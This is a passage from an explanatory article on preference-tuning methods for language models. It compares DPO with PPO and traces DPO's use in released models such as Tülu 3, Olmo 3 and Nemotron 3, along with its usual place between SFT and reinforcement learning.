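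PPO is also harder to use because its runs can fail. Ivison and colleagues found that training for more than one pass over the prompts sometimes made it collapse completely, and that several updates on the same batch also destabilized it. These failures, the weak public model in the 2023 dialogue test, and Xu and colleagues' first attempt on APPS suggest that many people who tried PPO would have ended up with a worse model than DPO would have given them. DPO can fail too, and it scored zero on CodeContests. In Li's experiments at 3 billion parameters, its accuracy also varied noticeably with the random seed.

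### DPO in released models

DPO became popular with developers of open models because it cost little to run. Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Mixtral-Instruct were early models trained with it. Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024, and the Allen Institute for AI used it for Tülu 3 later that year. Ivison and Lambert worked on Tülu 3, although a few months earlier they had compared DPO with PPO and recommended PPO with a large reward model for the best performance.

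According to Lambert, Tülu 3's developers found it useful to include some responses from the model they were training. The same institute used delta learning for Olmo 3, released in November 2025, pairing responses from a strong model with those of a much weaker one. Lambert thinks DPO suits such projects because their training data come from many teacher models.

Large companies have also used DPO. For Nemotron 3, from December 2025, Nvidia combined DPO with a second offline loss in a single stage, using responses that a reward model had scored.

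Lambert describes DPO as "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". He thinks most leading laboratories have enough engineers to run more complicated methods that can produce better models, and that DPO may add less when the earlier training is cleaner. This is an experienced developer's opinion, and leading laboratories publish too little about their training for others to test it.

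Accounts from 2026 often place DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting which texts a model has trained on, lists these three as the key parts of modern post-training and says that DPO typically follows SFT. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) uses the same order on a small Llama model, ending with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers. The developers of LFM2 and Thomson also used DPO before reinforcement learning.

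Using DPO before reinforcement learning fits the results of tests against PPO. DPO can improve chat and instruction following with little compute, using existing comparisons. Reinforcement learning can then use automatic checks on mathematics and code, where PPO's lead over DPO has been largest.

Some developers skip the middle stage. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose Instruct and Thinking versions both go straight from SFT to reinforcement learning with a variation of GRPO. Its developers could check the answer to every training prompt automatically, so they didn't need a reward model and avoided the noise it would have added. Other developers use preferences last. Zeng and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 first learned from automatically checked answers, after which it reasoned well but wrote poorly and sometimes mixed languages. Later stages of SFT and preference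 training improved its language.
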